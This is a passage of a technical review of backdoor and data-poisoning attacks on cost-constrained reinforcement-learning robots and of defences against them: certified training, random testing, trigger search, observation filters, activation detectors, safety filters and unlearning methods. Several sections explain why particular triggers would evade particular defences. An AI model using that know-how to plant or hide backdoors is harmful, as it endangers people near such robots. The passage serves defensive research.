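2. The trainer trains a separate subpolicy on each part.
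3. At each step, all subpolicies vote and the agent takes the most popular action.

Adding or removing one trajectory affects only one part, so it can change only one vote. An attacker who makes $K$ such changes can move at most $K$ votes from the leading action to the runner-up, which reduces the lead by at most $2K$. If the lead is greater than $2K$, the action cannot change. For example, if 40 of 50 subpolicies vote to brake and 10 to accelerate, the lead is 30, so the robot will still brake after any 14 changes. Replacing a trajectory counts as two changes, since it removes one and adds another.

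In some states, the winning action leads by only a few votes, and a wrong action there can be especially damaging. Two variants of the method therefore also count votes from recent steps, on the assumption that good actions change slowly. One uses a fixed number of steps, and the other chooses the number that gives the largest average lead.

The certificate for an action also applies to observations that contain a trigger. A few poisoned recordings can teach the trigger to only a few subpolicies, and the others can outvote them. But the certificate establishes only that the poison did not change the action, so if training on clean data would have led the robot into a hazard, the certified action will too.

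Rare hazards make partitioning less effective. The yard dataset with 950 honest crossings includes only 30 on the short route. If the trainer divides it into 50 parts, about 27 parts will contain no honest record of the short route's safety cost. The 18 poisoned crossings that were enough to mislead a learner in the yard could reach 18 parts, so a certificate for a choice between two routes would require at least 44 of the 50 votes for one of them. COPA also requires discrete actions, whereas the Safety-Gymnasium robots use continuous motor commands.

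COPA's second certificate is a lower bound on the total reward of an episode. COPA computes this bound by searching through every action that the poison could cause and taking the lowest total. The number of possibilities grows exponentially with the length of the episode, and the search works only in deterministic environments.

Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, replace the partition with differential privacy. This technique adds calibrated noise during training so that changing a few records can only slightly change the probability of any resulting policy. Their method certifies individual discrete actions and the expected total reward, and the reward certificate also covers continuous actions and random environments. The two levels of attack in their analysis are changes to whole trajectories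 during data collection and changes to single steps afterwards. If returns lie between 0 and $b$, one form of the reward certificate is

$$J(\tilde{\pi}) \geq e^{-\epsilon}\big(J(\pi) - b\eta\big),$$

where $\pi$ comes from clean data and $\tilde{\pi}$ from poisoned data. The privacy parameters $\epsilon$ and $\eta$ limit the influence of the poison, and the guarantee weakens as the attacker changes more records.

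On the Atari game Freeway, the method certified that the agent would keep more than half its reward with up to 70 of 976 trajectories (7.17%) poisoned. Liu and colleagues give the corresponding figure for COPA as 0.008%. The two percentages are not directly comparable, because COPA's applies to single, shortened episodes and presumably comes from a larger dataset, as 0.008% of 976 trajectories is less than a tenth of one trajectory. A fairer comparison used agents trained with each method on the same data to similar rewards. On average, an action in Freeway withstood 58.7 poisoned trajectories with the new method and 10.1 with COPA, but in Breakout the averages were only 7.6 and 6.6.

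The noise reduces performance even without an attack. The average Freeway score fell from 20.1 to between 16.0 and 16.9, depending on the amount of noise. In Breakout, one algorithm's score fell from 389 to 103 at the highest noise level.

Neither method certifies cost, but the privacy argument could. Liu and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the expected value of any bounded quantity that depends on the trained policy. Applied to cumulative cost, it becomes

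$$J_c(\tilde{\pi}) \leq e^{\epsilon} J_c(\pi) + b\eta,$$

with $b$ now the highest possible cost of an episode. If one ignores the last term, the amount of poison that halves the guaranteed reward doubles the guaranteed maximum cost. An agent with a clean cost of 12 would stay within a limit of 25, but the best feasible policy, whose cost is exactly 25, would have no certificate at all. The same inequality could apply to cost in triggered episodes, since this too depends only on the policy and a fixed trigger. No experiment has tested either version.

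### Random tests and chosen triggers

A buyer who receives only a finished policy cannot use these training methods. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) is designed for this situation. The buyer runs the policy in a simulator, adds random noise to its observations and actions, and counts an episode as a failure if the agent misses its goal or exceeds a cost budget. Counting missed goals as failures prevents a robot that stands still from passing as safe.

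The buyer uses the number of failures to calculate an upper limit on the true failure probability with the Clopper–Pearson method, which is valid for any number of episodes. After $N$ episodes without a failure, the limit at 90% confidence is $1 - 0.1^{1/N}$, so the buyer needs 45 faultless episodes to certify a failure probability of at most 5%. Repeating the test at different noise levels shows the conditions under which the policy is reliable enough to use. A second certificate bounds average reward and cost.

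Unlike COPA, CORE-RL includes the cost limit directly. Its main certificate is stricter than the usual constraint because it applies to each episode separately. The best feasible mixture in the yard exceeds the budget in four of seven episodes, so the buyer would reject it.

The calculation assumes that test episodes are independent and come from the same distribution. The certificate applies only to future episodes from that distribution, which an attacker can change by setting off a trigger. Suppose a backdoored robot passes 45 clean episodes and receives a certified failure rate of at most 5%. If the attacker triggers every tenth episode after deployment and the backdoor always works, the true failure rate is at least 10%.

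Random noise could activate a trigger by accident, but it is very unlikely to produce a specific one. For example, a trigger might be a cross of five vases, each of which must be within 0.1 units of its place in a square arena four units wide. A tester who placed all five vases at random would form the cross in about one in 290 billion episodes. Sensor noise does not move the vases. Adding more noise would not necessarily help, since it could make even a robot without a backdoor fail.

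Random tests can expose broad triggers, such as the passive one that activates whenever the robot comes near a hazard. To find a narrow trigger, a tester has to search for it deliberately or look for traces of it inside the network. GS and colleagues intend their certificates for natural noise and differences between simulation and reality, for which random sampling is appropriate.

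## Detecting or blocking a backdoor in a trained policy

A buyer who suspects a narrow trigger can search for it, remove it from the observations, look for traces of it in the network, or override the unsafe actions it causes. Researchers developed most of these defences for ordinary agents, whose backdoors lower the reward, so the defences could miss a backdoor that raises both reward and cost.

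### Searching for inputs that the critic values

Chen, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *BIRD*, exploit a side effect of reward poisoning. A critic trained on the poisoned rewards learns to expect a high return whenever the trigger is present. The buyer needs the policy, its critic and a clean copy of the environment, and searches for the change $\Delta$ to the observations that maximises the critic's estimate:

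$$\max_\Delta \; \mathbb{E}_s\big[\,Q(s+\Delta,\; \pi(s+\Delta))\,\big].$$

Two penalties favour small, compact changes, because most triggers in earlier attacks were patches on a screen.

This search produces some $\Delta$ for every policy, including clean ones. The buyer therefore runs the policy with and without $\Delta$ and compares the rewards that the environment really pays:

$$\phi = \frac{J(\pi, \Delta) - J(\pi)}{J_{\text{range}}},$$

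where $J_{\text{range}}$ is the largest possible difference in reward. If $\Delta$ resembles a planted trigger, the agent fails its task and $\phi$ is close to −1. A clean critic learned from true rewards, so its $\Delta$ should raise the reward or leave it unchanged. The buyer treats the policy as backdoored if $\phi \leq -0.9$.

The buyer could try to repair the policy by retraining it with the recovered trigger present and the true rewards restored. This often left the real trigger working, because the recovered one was only similar to it. The two triggers strongly activated many of the same neurons, so BIRD first resets the 10 to 30 neurons that respond most to the recovered trigger, then retrains the whole network while penalising changes to its clean behaviour. In a cooperative battle game, the repaired agents won 90.7% of triggered rounds, compared with 6.7% without the reset.

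The table shows average scores in two Atari games that TrojDRL had backdoored. The subspace filter is an earlier defence, explained below.

| Defence | Breakout, clean | Breakout, triggered | Qbert, clean | Qbert, triggered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 298 | 8 | 13,488 | 150 |
| Retraining on clean episodes | 317 | 11 | 13,151 | 173 |
| Subspace filter | 142 | 140 | 4,941 | 6,180 |
| BIRD | 320 | 269 | 13,389 | 12,694 |

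Chen and colleagues tested detection on five backdoored and five clean policies in each of nine settings. The F1 score, which falls with both missed backdoors and false alarms, was perfect or nearly perfect in several settings. It was 0.667 in the two-player game You Shall Not Pass, which implies that at least three of the ten decisions were wrong. The threshold of −0.9 also relies on the policy performing almost optimally when clean.

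### Searching with an opponent or a planner

A buyer without a trustworthy critic can search for inputs that make the agent fail in practice. Guo, Li and colleagues (2022), in *PolicyCleanse*, a different group from the designers of PNAct, do this for two-player games in which the trigger is a sequence of moves by the opponent. The attack they study, BackdooRL, trains one network to imitate both a winning policy and a policy that loses quickly. Their search has four steps:

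1. Freeze the suspect agent and train a new opponent whose reward is the negative of the agent's.
2. Let the opponent act for 10 or 40 steps, depending on the game, then make it stand still for 50 steps while the agent's rewards add up. A triggered agent can take several steps to fail.
3. Count the opponent's moves as a trigger if a humanoid agent falls over. For four-legged agents, count them if the loss of reward is an extreme outlier compared with 500 runs against a motionless opponent.
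4. Repeat the search from different random starting conditions.

For each game, the method correctly classified all 50 backdoored and all 50 clean agents. Individual searches were much less reliable, with success rates as low as 11.6% for four-legged agents after 2,000 training rounds. At that rate, a tester would need 38 independent searches for a 99% chance of finding the trigger.

Guo and colleagues repair the agent by replacing its actions in the failed episodes with actions that earn more reward, then training it to imitate a mixture of these corrected episodes and normal ones.

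*Plan2Cleanse* (Chen, Chin and colleagues, 2026) replaces the trained opponent with Monte Carlo tree search, which tries out sequences of actions in a simulator and explores the promising ones further. Each branch is a possible sequence of trigger actions, scored by how much reward the suspect agent loses. The search picks some new actions at random and others close to the most damaging action found so far. The tester needs a simulator but not the network's weights.

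With 1,000 episodes per search, the planner found a trigger in 99.7% of searches on a humanoid game and 94.6% on a game with four-legged robots. PolicyCleanse found one in 60.9% and 59.5%, respectively. The gap was largest for a simulated mobile network whose backdoor rarely responded to its trigger, where the planner succeeded in 73.5% of searches and PolicyCleanse in 12.1%. The planner produced no false alarms on clean agents. Neither method can guarantee that an agent is clean, because the search may miss a rare trigger.

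The planner can also protect a running agent. When the opponent's action resembles part of a known trigger, the planner simulates several possible responses and picks the one with the highest predicted reward. In the humanoid game, this raised the win rate under attack from 34.7% to 53.3%, but each decision required about 2,000 simulated steps. In the four-legged game, the win rate reached 31.3%, less than the 40.3% that PolicyCleanse achieved by retraining.

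SHINE, which Yuan and colleagues presented in 2024, reconstructs the trigger and retrains the policy to ignore it. Chen and colleagues left SHINE out of their comparison because they could not reproduce its published performance, even with the official code and help from its first author. Their study therefore provides no independent measurement of how well SHINE works.

### Triggers that raise cost and reward

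These searches would have trouble detecting PNAct, which combines a safe and an unsafe policy. The trigger raised the student's average reward in 44 of the 45 settings that Guo and colleagues tested, and in the other setting the reward fell only from 9.1 to 6.9. Even a tester who guessed the exact arrangement of vases that forms the trigger would therefore not see the collapse in reward that BIRD is designed to detect. Under BIRD's rule, the usual increase in reward would count as a sign of a clean policy.

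Guo and colleagues argue that neither BIRD nor PolicyCleanse applies to their attack, PNAct, but they did not test either defence. They consider BIRD unsuitable because PNAct does not poison rewards, and PolicyCleanse unsuitable because there is no opponent. The first reason is incomplete, because BackdooRL also works by imitation and BIRD had some success against it, raising the win rate under attack from 16.5% to 46.7% in You Shall Not Pass. PNAct's critic learns from true rewards, which are higher in triggered episodes, so BIRD's search might find the trigger. But BIRD's next step, a comparison of rewards, would then reject it.

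The second reason applies to PolicyCleanse as published, but a tester could treat vase placement as an opponent's move. Chen and colleagues already do something similar for screen patches by letting the planner choose where the patch goes.

BIRD would also struggle with Jiang and colleagues' logic-based attack, although that attack poisons rewards. In the earlier made-up Goal run, touching the hazard lowers the final reward from 0.1 to −0.1. Dividing this change by the width of the reward range, −1.5 to 0.1, gives −0.125, far from the threshold of −0.9. The loss would be larger if the triggered robot also failed to reach its goal.

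An obvious alternative is to search for observations that maximise the cost critic's estimate, then check whether the real cost exceeds $\kappa$. For PNAct this is plausible, since its cost critic learns from the true costs of triggered episodes. However, there are three difficulties:

- Honest safe agents can fail the test too. As Liu and colleagues found, small changes to the observations can push an untampered agent far over its limit. The tester would need an honest policy for comparison, or would have to move real objects instead of altering sensor readings.
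- The attacker may supply a different critic. A new critic that the buyer trains on clean episodes knows nothing about the trigger.
- If the attacker planted the backdoor with false cost labels, the critic expects triggered episodes to be cheap. The tester would then have to search for low estimated costs and check whether the real costs are high.

A search based on measured cost does not use the attacker's critic. Chen and colleagues say that a tester can use safety violations as the planner's score, but their main-text experiments have no cost limit. In 2025, Guo and colleagues wrote that no existing defence addressed backdoors that raise cost.

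How much testing is needed would depend on how strong the backdoor is. For the Point student with costs of 22.9 and 55.2, ten episodes with each arrangement would usually be enough to notice the difference, if the reported spreads are standard deviations. But the tester would first have to find the right arrangement. A planner could find it faster than random placement only if an almost correct arrangement raised the cost a little.

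The repairs would also have to include the cost limit, for example by using the penalised reward $r - \lambda c$. In the yard, the short route earns more than the detour, so retraining on reward alone would teach the robot to keep taking the short route when triggered, and the planner's online correction would also select that route.

### Filtering the observations

If the buyer can remove the trigger before the policy sees it, there is no need to find out what it looks like. Bharti and colleagues proposed a filter of this kind in 2022. The buyer runs the policy in a trusted environment and records its observations. Singular value decomposition, a standard technique from linear algebra, then finds the directions in which these observations vary most. If $u_1, \dots, u_d$ are the main directions, they span the safe subspace $E$, and the filter replaces each observation $s$ with its projection

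$$\text{Proj}_E(s) = \sum_{i=1}^{d} u_i u_i^\top s.$$

*Cooperative Backdoor Attack in Decentralized Reinforcement Learning with Theoretical Guarantee* (2024) sets out two assumptions for this setting. Clean observations must extend only a limited distance outside $E$, and the trigger must lie entirely outside it. If the trigger adds $\delta$ to the observation, the second assumption gives

$$\text{Proj}_E(s + \delta) = \text{Proj}_E(s) + \text{Proj}_E(\delta) = \text{Proj}_E(s),$$

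so the trigger disappears. The first assumption limits how much genuine information disappears with it. The policy must also respond smoothly, so that losing a little detail changes its actions only a little.

This filter could work against the active trigger of Jiang and colleagues. If the attacker falsifies a vertical acceleration reading that hardly changes in normal driving, and the filter works with deviations from the average, this direction falls outside $E$ and the false reading has no effect. But a horizontal reading changes whenever the robot speeds up or turns, so a trigger that uses it may pass through.

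The vases in PNAct would probably get through the filter. They stand in random places during clean episodes, so each of the 16 lidar readings for vases varies. If $E$ contains all 16 directions, it also contains every combination of them, including the trigger. The same applies to the *SleeperNets* trigger, an impossible combination of vase readings, because a linear filter can't remove unusual combinations of ordinary directions. A passive trigger also passes through, since being near a hazard is part of normal driving.

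Tests on ordinary agents have given conflicting results about the filter's side effects. In the BIRD study, the filter halved the clean Breakout score, as the table above shows. Chen and colleagues suspect that the projection distorted genuine observations. In the *Plan2Cleanse* study, the filter lowered the clean Breakout score only from 22.9 to 21.5 and raised the triggered score from 16.3 to 21.5. However, the backdoor in that study was much weaker before filtering, and the two studies measured scores on different scales. *ORAN-DEFEND* (2026), which uses a subspace filter for agents that control radio networks, reports complete recovery even with eight clean observations. Its attacker can place the trigger only outside the subspace, so this result does not apply to triggers that look like normal observations.

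### Traces in the network's activations

*Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space* (2024) presents a trigger that resembles normal observations and evades existing filters. It proposes detecting the trigger from the policy's neuron activations, which differed measurably between the trigger and the agent's normal goal. A classifier learned to recognise this difference while the agent was running, with an AUC of up to 0.96. At that AUC, it would rate a random triggered example as more suspicious than a random clean one about 96% of the time.

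A detector that wrongly flags 1% of clean steps would raise about ten false alarms in every clean episode of 1,000 steps. The operator could wait for several alarms in a row before intervening, but a robot already close to a hazard may not have that much time.

Activations are a promising signal for constrained agents because they do not depend on whether the reward rises or falls. A PNAct student's network has to represent the cross of vases somewhere for the trigger to change its behaviour. With a passive trigger, the signal would be harder to interpret, since a clean safe policy should also respond differently near a hazard. The detector would have to distinguish the collision the attacker trained in from normal avoidance.

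Another method, universal Trojan signatures, evaluates the whole policy instead of individual steps. Chen and colleagues describe training a classifier on policies already labelled as clean or backdoored. Applying the method to safe agents would require a training set that includes policies with cost-raising backdoors. *BehaviorGuard* (2026) presents a further defence for agents that are already running.

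### Checking sensors and rewards

Jiang and colleagues suggest, but do not test, three defences for physical systems. The first compares each sensor reading with the value that a model of the system predicts. The second checks whether the rewards during training fit the observations. The third, recovery, uses the system model and earlier trusted readings to estimate the true state and return the system to safety.

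They point out that the sensor check misses the weak passive attack, which changes only rewards. The other entries in the table follow from which signals each attack changes.

| Attack | Sensor check during training | Sensor check after deployment | Reward check during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active, strong or weak | Can find the false reading | Can find the false reading | Can find the false reward |
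| Strong passive | Works only if it predicts from the policy's chosen action | Misses it | Can find the false reward |
| Weak passive | Misses it | Misses it | Can find the false reward |
| PNAct | Client has no access | Misses it | Client has no access |

The reward check should work particularly well for agents trained from logical rules, because the user can recompute the correct reward from the rule and the recorded positions. In Jiang and colleagues' experiments, the attacker added 50 to the reward or subtracted 50 from it, while honest rewards on the Goal task were rarely far from zero. The rule does not use the falsified acceleration reading, so that reading would not hide the difference. An attacker who also falsified the positions could make the false reward appear consistent with the rule.

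Only someone who can observe the training can run this check. It also misses attacks that leave the reward unchanged, such as the tampered simulator in *Beware Untrusted Simulators*. For agents with a separate cost, the user would also need to check the cost labels, ideally against an independent record of where the robot was.

Recovery could neutralise an active trigger by replacing the false reading with the predicted one. If it intervenes only after a sensor alarm, it would do nothing against a passive trigger or rearranged vases, because all the readings are true in those cases.

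### Safety filters outside the policy

A safety filter checks each action before the robot carries it out and replaces unsafe ones. This does not require knowing whether the policy has a backdoor. Two common designs are shielding and control barrier functions.

Shielding uses a simplified model with a finite number of states. For each state, the designer works out in advance which actions leave the robot able to keep obeying the safety rule. If the policy chooses any other action, the shield substitutes a permitted one.

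A control barrier function $h(x)$ is positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. It could be the distance to the edge of a hazard, for example. If $f(x,u)$ is the predicted next state after action $u$, the filter chooses the action closest to the policy's choice that satisfies

$$h\big(f(x,u)\big) \geq (1-\alpha)\,h(x), \qquad 0 < \alpha \leq 1.$$

Suppose the robot is 1 metre from a hazard and $\alpha = 0.2$. A backdoor triggers a move of 0.5 metres towards the hazard, but the filter limits it to 0.2 metres. The limit then falls to 0.16 metres at the next step and 0.128 metres at the one after. After $t$ steps the distance is at least $0.8^t$ metres, so the robot never enters the hazard, whatever the policy outputs. This guarantee holds only if there is always a permitted action, which may not be true for a fast vehicle that cannot brake in time.

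The guarantee also depends on the model. If the floor is slippery and the robot slides 5 centimetres further than predicted at every step, the distance follows $h_{t+1} = 0.8\,h_t - 0.05$. A robot that keeps pushing towards the hazard crosses the hazard's edge at the eighth step and can end up almost 25 centimetres inside. The designer could prevent this by treating the hazard as 25 centimetres larger, but only if they know the maximum error.

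False sensor readings are more dangerous because the attacker chooses them. If an attacker makes a hazard 10 centimetres away appear to be a metre away, the filter allows a move of 20 centimetres and the robot drives into the hazard. A false acceleration reading, like the active trigger of Jiang and colleagues, would not mislead a filter that measures distance with an independent lidar. Rearranged vases would not mislead it either, as long as it still detects the hazards correctly. The filter should therefore have its own sensors, and its model should not come from the supplier of the policy or simulator, because a tampered simulator that leaves out a hazard could otherwise corrupt both the policy and the filter.

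The filter must also enforce the right limit. A filter that enforced only the average cost would still allow some triggered violations. One that applied the limit to every episode would stop the backdoor by blocking the yard's short route completely, but this would also reduce the best expected reward of a robot without the backdoor from about 8.7 to 7.

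## Removing the influence of poisoned data

A safety filter blocks unsafe actions but leaves the corrupted policy in place. An owner who has the training data and knows which records are poisoned can try to repair the policy itself. The owner divides the data into a forget set of the poisoned records and a keep set of the rest. The owner can then train a new policy on the keep set, fine-tune the existing policy on it, or use an unlearning method, which also uses the forget set to undo what the policy learned from the poisoned records.

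### Retraining, fine-tuning and TrajDeleter

Retraining from scratch without the forget set removes its influence completely, but takes about as long as the original training. *Exact Unlearning in Reinforcement Learning* (Nguyen-Tang and Arora, 2026) describes an algorithm that achieves the same result with a fraction of the computation, but it only works for problems small enough to store every state and action in a table.

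Fine-tuning on the retained data is much faster than retraining from scratch, but it corrects only the behavior that this data contains evidence about. If the clean trajectories rarely include hazardous states, further training on them does little to change what the policy learned from the poisoned data about how to act in those states.

Gong, Li and colleagues (2024), in *TrajDeleter*, presented the first practical unlearning method for whole trajectories in ordinary offline reinforcement learning. It has two phases. For 8,000 updates, the agent maximises

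$$\mathbb{E}_{s \sim D_k}\big[Q(s,\pi(s))\big] - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{s \sim D_f}\big[Q(s,\pi(s))\big],$$

where $D_k$ is the keep set, $D_f$ is the forget set and $\lambda = 1$. The agent therefore learns to do well in keep-set states and badly in forget-set states. In the next 2,000 updates, its value estimates on the keep set move back towards those of the original agent, which stabilises training.

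An auditing program checks the result by comparing the agent's value estimates along each trajectory in the forget set with those of agents that trained on it. The table shows the share of these trajectories that still appeared to influence the agent, averaged over six algorithms, when the forget set was 1% of the data.

| Repair | Hopper | Half-cheetah | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 1.6% | 0.0% | 1.5% |
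| Fine-tuning | 74.4% | 52.8% | 62.4% |
| TrajDeleter | 6.8% | 0.3% | 8.6% |

Fine-tuning and TrajDeleter each took less than four minutes, compared with more than three hours for retraining. But the audit favours TrajDeleter because TrajDeleter is designed to lower the value estimates that the audit examines. A trajectory counts as forgotten if these estimates differ enough from the original estimates, whether or not they resemble those of a retrained agent. The forgotten trajectories in this test were also ordinary, so the figures do not measure how much harmful behaviour remained.

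In a separate test, poisoned actions reduced the average return by 37.0%, 7.0% and 18.8% on the three tasks. TrajDeleter brought the average return on each task to within 2% of the return of an agent retrained on clean data. Gong and colleagues did not include fine-tuning in this comparison, so fine-tuning might have worked too.

Acting badly in forget-set states is a reasonable sign that an agent no longer remembers someone's private data. It is the wrong aim for a robot that learned from poisoned data to drive through a hazard, because the robot should act safely there after unlearning. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (Goel, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024) makes this distinction for image classifiers. Removing private data usually makes a model slightly worse, whereas removing manipulated data should improve it on the inputs that the manipulation affected.

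TrajDeleter's second phase may also restore errors caused by poisoning, because it pulls the repaired critic back towards the original critic's estimates for keep-set states. Those estimates may be wrong too, since false values spread backwards to earlier states as a critic is trained.

### How Safe-RULE changes the critics

*Safe-RULE*, by Jiang and colleagues, extends unlearning to agents with a cost limit. The repair runs for 5,000 steps, each of which has four parts:

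1. Draw a batch from the keep set and a batch from the forget set.
2. Update the reward and cost critics in the ordinary way on the keep set. On the forget set, push the reward estimates down and the cost estimates up.
3. Update the actor, the network that chooses actions, with one loss for each batch.
4. Adjust the weight of the actor's forget loss.

On the forget set, the critics minimise

$$L_r = \mathbb{E}_{D_f}\big[\text{softplus}\big(Q_r(s,a) - \bar{Q}_r\big)\big], \qquad L_c = \mathbb{E}_{D_f}\big[\text{softplus}\big(\kappa + \sigma - Q_c(s,a)\big)\big],$$

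where $\text{softplus}(x) = \ln(1+e^x)$ is a smooth version of $\max(0,x)$. The first loss is large while the estimated reward of a poisoned action is above the reference $\bar{Q}_r$. The second is large while its estimated cost is below $\kappa + \sigma$, which is 10.5 in the experiments. The reference is a percentile of the reward targets in the keep set. The main text puts it at the 30th percentile and the list of settings at the 50th.

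Safe-RULE does more than make the critic forget the poisoned data. A critic retrained on the keep set would learn nothing about a poisoned action that is absent from that set, while Safe-RULE's critic learns that the action is unsafe and unrewarding. This in effect corrects the false cost label on trajectories that passed through hazards, though it replaces one false label with another on poisoned trajectories that were unrewarding but safe.

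### What the lemma guarantees

Jiang and colleagues prove that if the average cost loss $L_c$ is at most $\varepsilon$, then

$$\Pr_{(s,a) \sim D_f}\big(Q_c(s,a) \leq \kappa\big) \leq \frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma}.$$

The left side is the share of forget-set samples that the cost critic still rates as safe. Each of these samples has a loss of at least $\sigma$, so if the average loss is small, this share must also be small.

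The bound is informative only when the estimates are well above the target. If every estimate were 10.5, the loss would be $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ and the bound would be 139%. Limiting the share to 10% requires $\varepsilon = 0.05$, which means an average estimate of about 13.5 or more. Jiang and colleagues do not report the loss their critics reached.

They also argue that the bound would be meaningless without the margin $\sigma$, but this is true only because their proof replaces softplus with the smaller $\max(0,x)$. With softplus, a sample rated as safe has a loss of at least $\ln(1+e^\sigma)$, so the share is at most $\varepsilon/\ln(1+e^\sigma)$. For $\sigma = 0.5$ this is $\varepsilon/0.97$, almost twice as tight as the published bound, and with no margin it is still $\varepsilon/0.69$.

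Either version concerns only the critic's predictions about recorded actions, not which actions the repaired agent will take or their costs. The critic's estimates and the costs measured in testing may also be on different scales. With a discount factor of 0.99, an agent that is unsafe at one step in ten has an expected discounted cost of about 10, but a total cost of 100 over a 1,000-step episode. Unless the software rescales one of the two numbers, an estimate that just meets the critic's threshold can correspond to a serious violation in testing.

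### The actor's forget term

The actor minimises $L_{\text{keep}} + \beta_f L_{\text{forget}}$. Each loss evaluates the action that the policy itself would take, $a = \pi(s)$:

$$L_{\text{keep}} = \mathbb{E}_{D_k}\big[-\mathbb{1}[Q_c \leq \kappa]\,Q_r + \text{softplus}(Q_c - \kappa)\big],$$

$$L_{\text{forget}} = \mathbb{E}_{D_f}\big[\mathbb{1}[Q_c \geq \kappa]\,Q_r + \text{softplus}(\kappa + \sigma - Q_c)\big].$$

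The keep loss rewards actions that look safe and penalises those that look too costly. The last part of the forget loss does the opposite, because it falls as the estimated cost rises. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that, in forget-set states, it moves the actor towards actions considered unsafe, and say that this shifts the policy away from poisoned regions.

That explanation holds only at the start of the repair. While the critic's estimates still reflect the false labels, the poisoned action has a low estimated cost, so a preference for actions with higher estimated costs leads away from it. Once the critic has learned that the poisoned action has a high cost, the same preference leads back towards it.

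To see the effect in the yard, suppose the critics have learned the true values of both routes, with $\kappa = 25$ and $\sigma = 0.5$. The table gives the losses, which the actor is trained to minimize.

| Loss | Detour (reward 7, cost 5) | Short route (reward 10, cost 40) |
|---|---|---|
| Keep | −7 | 15 |
| Forget | 20.5 | 10 |

If the starting point is equally common in both batches, the keep loss outweighs the forget loss, because the robot would prefer the short route only with a weight $\beta_f$ above 2.1, and the method caps the weight at 1. In a state that appears only in the forget set, however, the keep loss doesn't counteract the forget loss, and the robot prefers the short route at any weight. Poisoned trajectories in which the robot seeks out hazards are likely to contain such states. A repaired robot that slipped or was pushed into one might then choose to stay in danger.

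The rule for the weight has the same problem. It first calculates a "forgetting gap",

$$\Delta = \kappa + \sigma - \mathbb{E}_{D_f}\big[Q_c(s,\pi(s))\big],$$

then adds $0.25\Delta$ to $\beta_f$ and keeps the result between 0.01 and 1. If the policy's actions in forget-set states have an average estimated cost of 5, the gap is 5.5, and the weight jumps to its maximum in one step. The rule therefore treats a policy that already acts safely in those states as one that has not forgotten enough.

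The experiments do not show this harm in ordinary test episodes. In 16 comparisons under the Max Cost attack, fixing the weight at 1 gave a lower cost than the adaptive rule in nine and a higher cost in five. The adaptive rule mainly preserved reward, which was higher than with the fixed weight in 14 of the 16. With BCQ-Lag on AntVelocity, for example, the repair reduced reward by 23 with the adaptive weight and by 739 with the fixed one. But agents may rarely have visited forget-set states during these tests. Starting episodes in those states and measuring the true cost would test for the harm directly. A safer design might also apply the keep loss's cost penalty, $\text{softplus}(Q_c - \kappa)$, to the forget set.

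COptiDICE does not have this problem, because it lacks the usual critics and Jiang and colleagues adapted the method to COptiDICE. Its actor lowers the probability of the recorded poisoned actions, which fits the stated aim.

### Costs and rewards after repair

The repair reduced cost in 80 of the 96 combinations of algorithm, task, attack and poisoning rate. The table shows some of the best and worst results. The cost limit is 10.

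| Algorithm and task | Attack | Cost before and after | Reward before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| BCQ-Lag, CarCircle | Max Cost, 5% | 88.8, 10.2 | 285, 314 |
| BCQ-Lag, CarCircle | Max Cost, 15% | 136.2, 34.4 | 331, 365 |
| BEAR-Lag, AntVelocity | Max Cost, 15% | 520.3, 2.3 | 2,738, 2,535 |
| BCQ-Lag, AntVelocity | Max Cost, 15% | 74.2, 10.1 | 2,898, 1,801 |
| CPQ, PointGoal | Max Cost, 15% | 42.1, 21.9 | 0.1, 0.1 |
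| COptiDICE, PointGoal | Max Reward, 5% | 60.6, 10.3 | 15.6, 5.9 |
| BCQ-Lag, AntVelocity | Min Reward, 15% | 5.1, 6.8 | 2,678, 2,135 |
| CPQ, AntVelocity | Max Reward, 5% | 0.0, 1.5 | −2,999, 1,242 |

After repair, 46 of the 77 poisoned policies that had exceeded the limit met it, and no policy that had already met the limit exceeded it. The results depended heavily on the algorithm: 23 of the 24 CPQ policies and 22 of the BEAR-Lag policies met the limit after repair, compared with 12 for COptiDICE and eight for BCQ-Lag.

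Reward fell in 35 of the 96 cases. Some loss is unavoidable if the poisoned policy earned its reward by breaking the limit, for example when a robot runs too fast. But BCQ-Lag on AntVelocity lost 38% of its reward under the Max Cost attack and still ended slightly over the limit. Under the Min Reward attack, both cost and reward got worse. CPQ on PointGoal halved its cost, but the cost was still twice the limit and the agent made almost no progress towards the goal.

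A rise in cost is not always a failure. In the last row of the table, a previously useless robot learned to run at a cost of only 1.5. As noted earlier, though, the poison probably did not cause CPQ's failure on this task.

Some of the reductions in cost may also come from the new keep loss, modelled on CPQ's, that Safe-RULE gives every actor-critic algorithm. Repaired BCQ-Lag policies had costs of 7 to 36 on AntVelocity, whereas the BCQ-Lag policies that Liu and colleagues trained on clean data had a cost of roughly 142. Removing poison should not make a policy much safer than one trained on clean data, so the new loss probably accounts for part of the improvement. Applying Safe-RULE to an unpoisoned policy would show how much.

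The figures are also less precise than they look. For BCQ-Lag on CarCircle with 5% Max Cost poison, the cost after repair is above the limit in the main results (10.2) but below it in the comparison of critic updates (7.6), although the two settings appear to be the same.

That comparison also tests how much the critic updates contribute. With them, reward was higher in ten of 16 cases and lower in five, while cost was higher in eight and lower in seven. Correcting the critics therefore seems to improve task performance more than safety.

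### Comparison with a cost-aware TrajDeleter

The original TrajDeleter ignores cost, so Jiang and colleagues also built a version that uses a cost estimate when it updates the actor. They conclude that this version still performs worse than Safe-RULE, but their results support this only for reward, not for cost. On CarCircle with 5% Max Cost poison, the cost-aware TrajDeleter reduced BCQ-Lag's cost to 1.7 and earned a reward of 272, compared with a cost of 10.2 and a reward of 314 for Safe-RULE.

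The table counts which method did better in the 24 cases for each algorithm. The remaining cases are ties.

| Algorithm | Lower cost: Safe-RULE | Lower cost: TrajDeleter | Higher reward: Safe-RULE | Higher reward: TrajDeleter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BCQ-Lag | 8 | 15 | 15 | 9 |
| CPQ | 5 | 10 | 20 | 0 |
| BEAR-Lag | 6 | 16 | 23 | 1 |
| COptiDICE | 8 | 16 | 8 | 16 |

Overall, 69 policies met the limit after the cost-aware TrajDeleter and 65 after Safe-RULE. With CPQ and BEAR-Lag, TrajDeleter's low costs often came from robots that hardly did their task. BEAR-Lag on CarCircle, for example, earned a reward of 6 after TrajDeleter and 353 after Safe-RULE. Safe-RULE is the better repair in such cases. With COptiDICE, TrajDeleter did better more often on both reward and cost.

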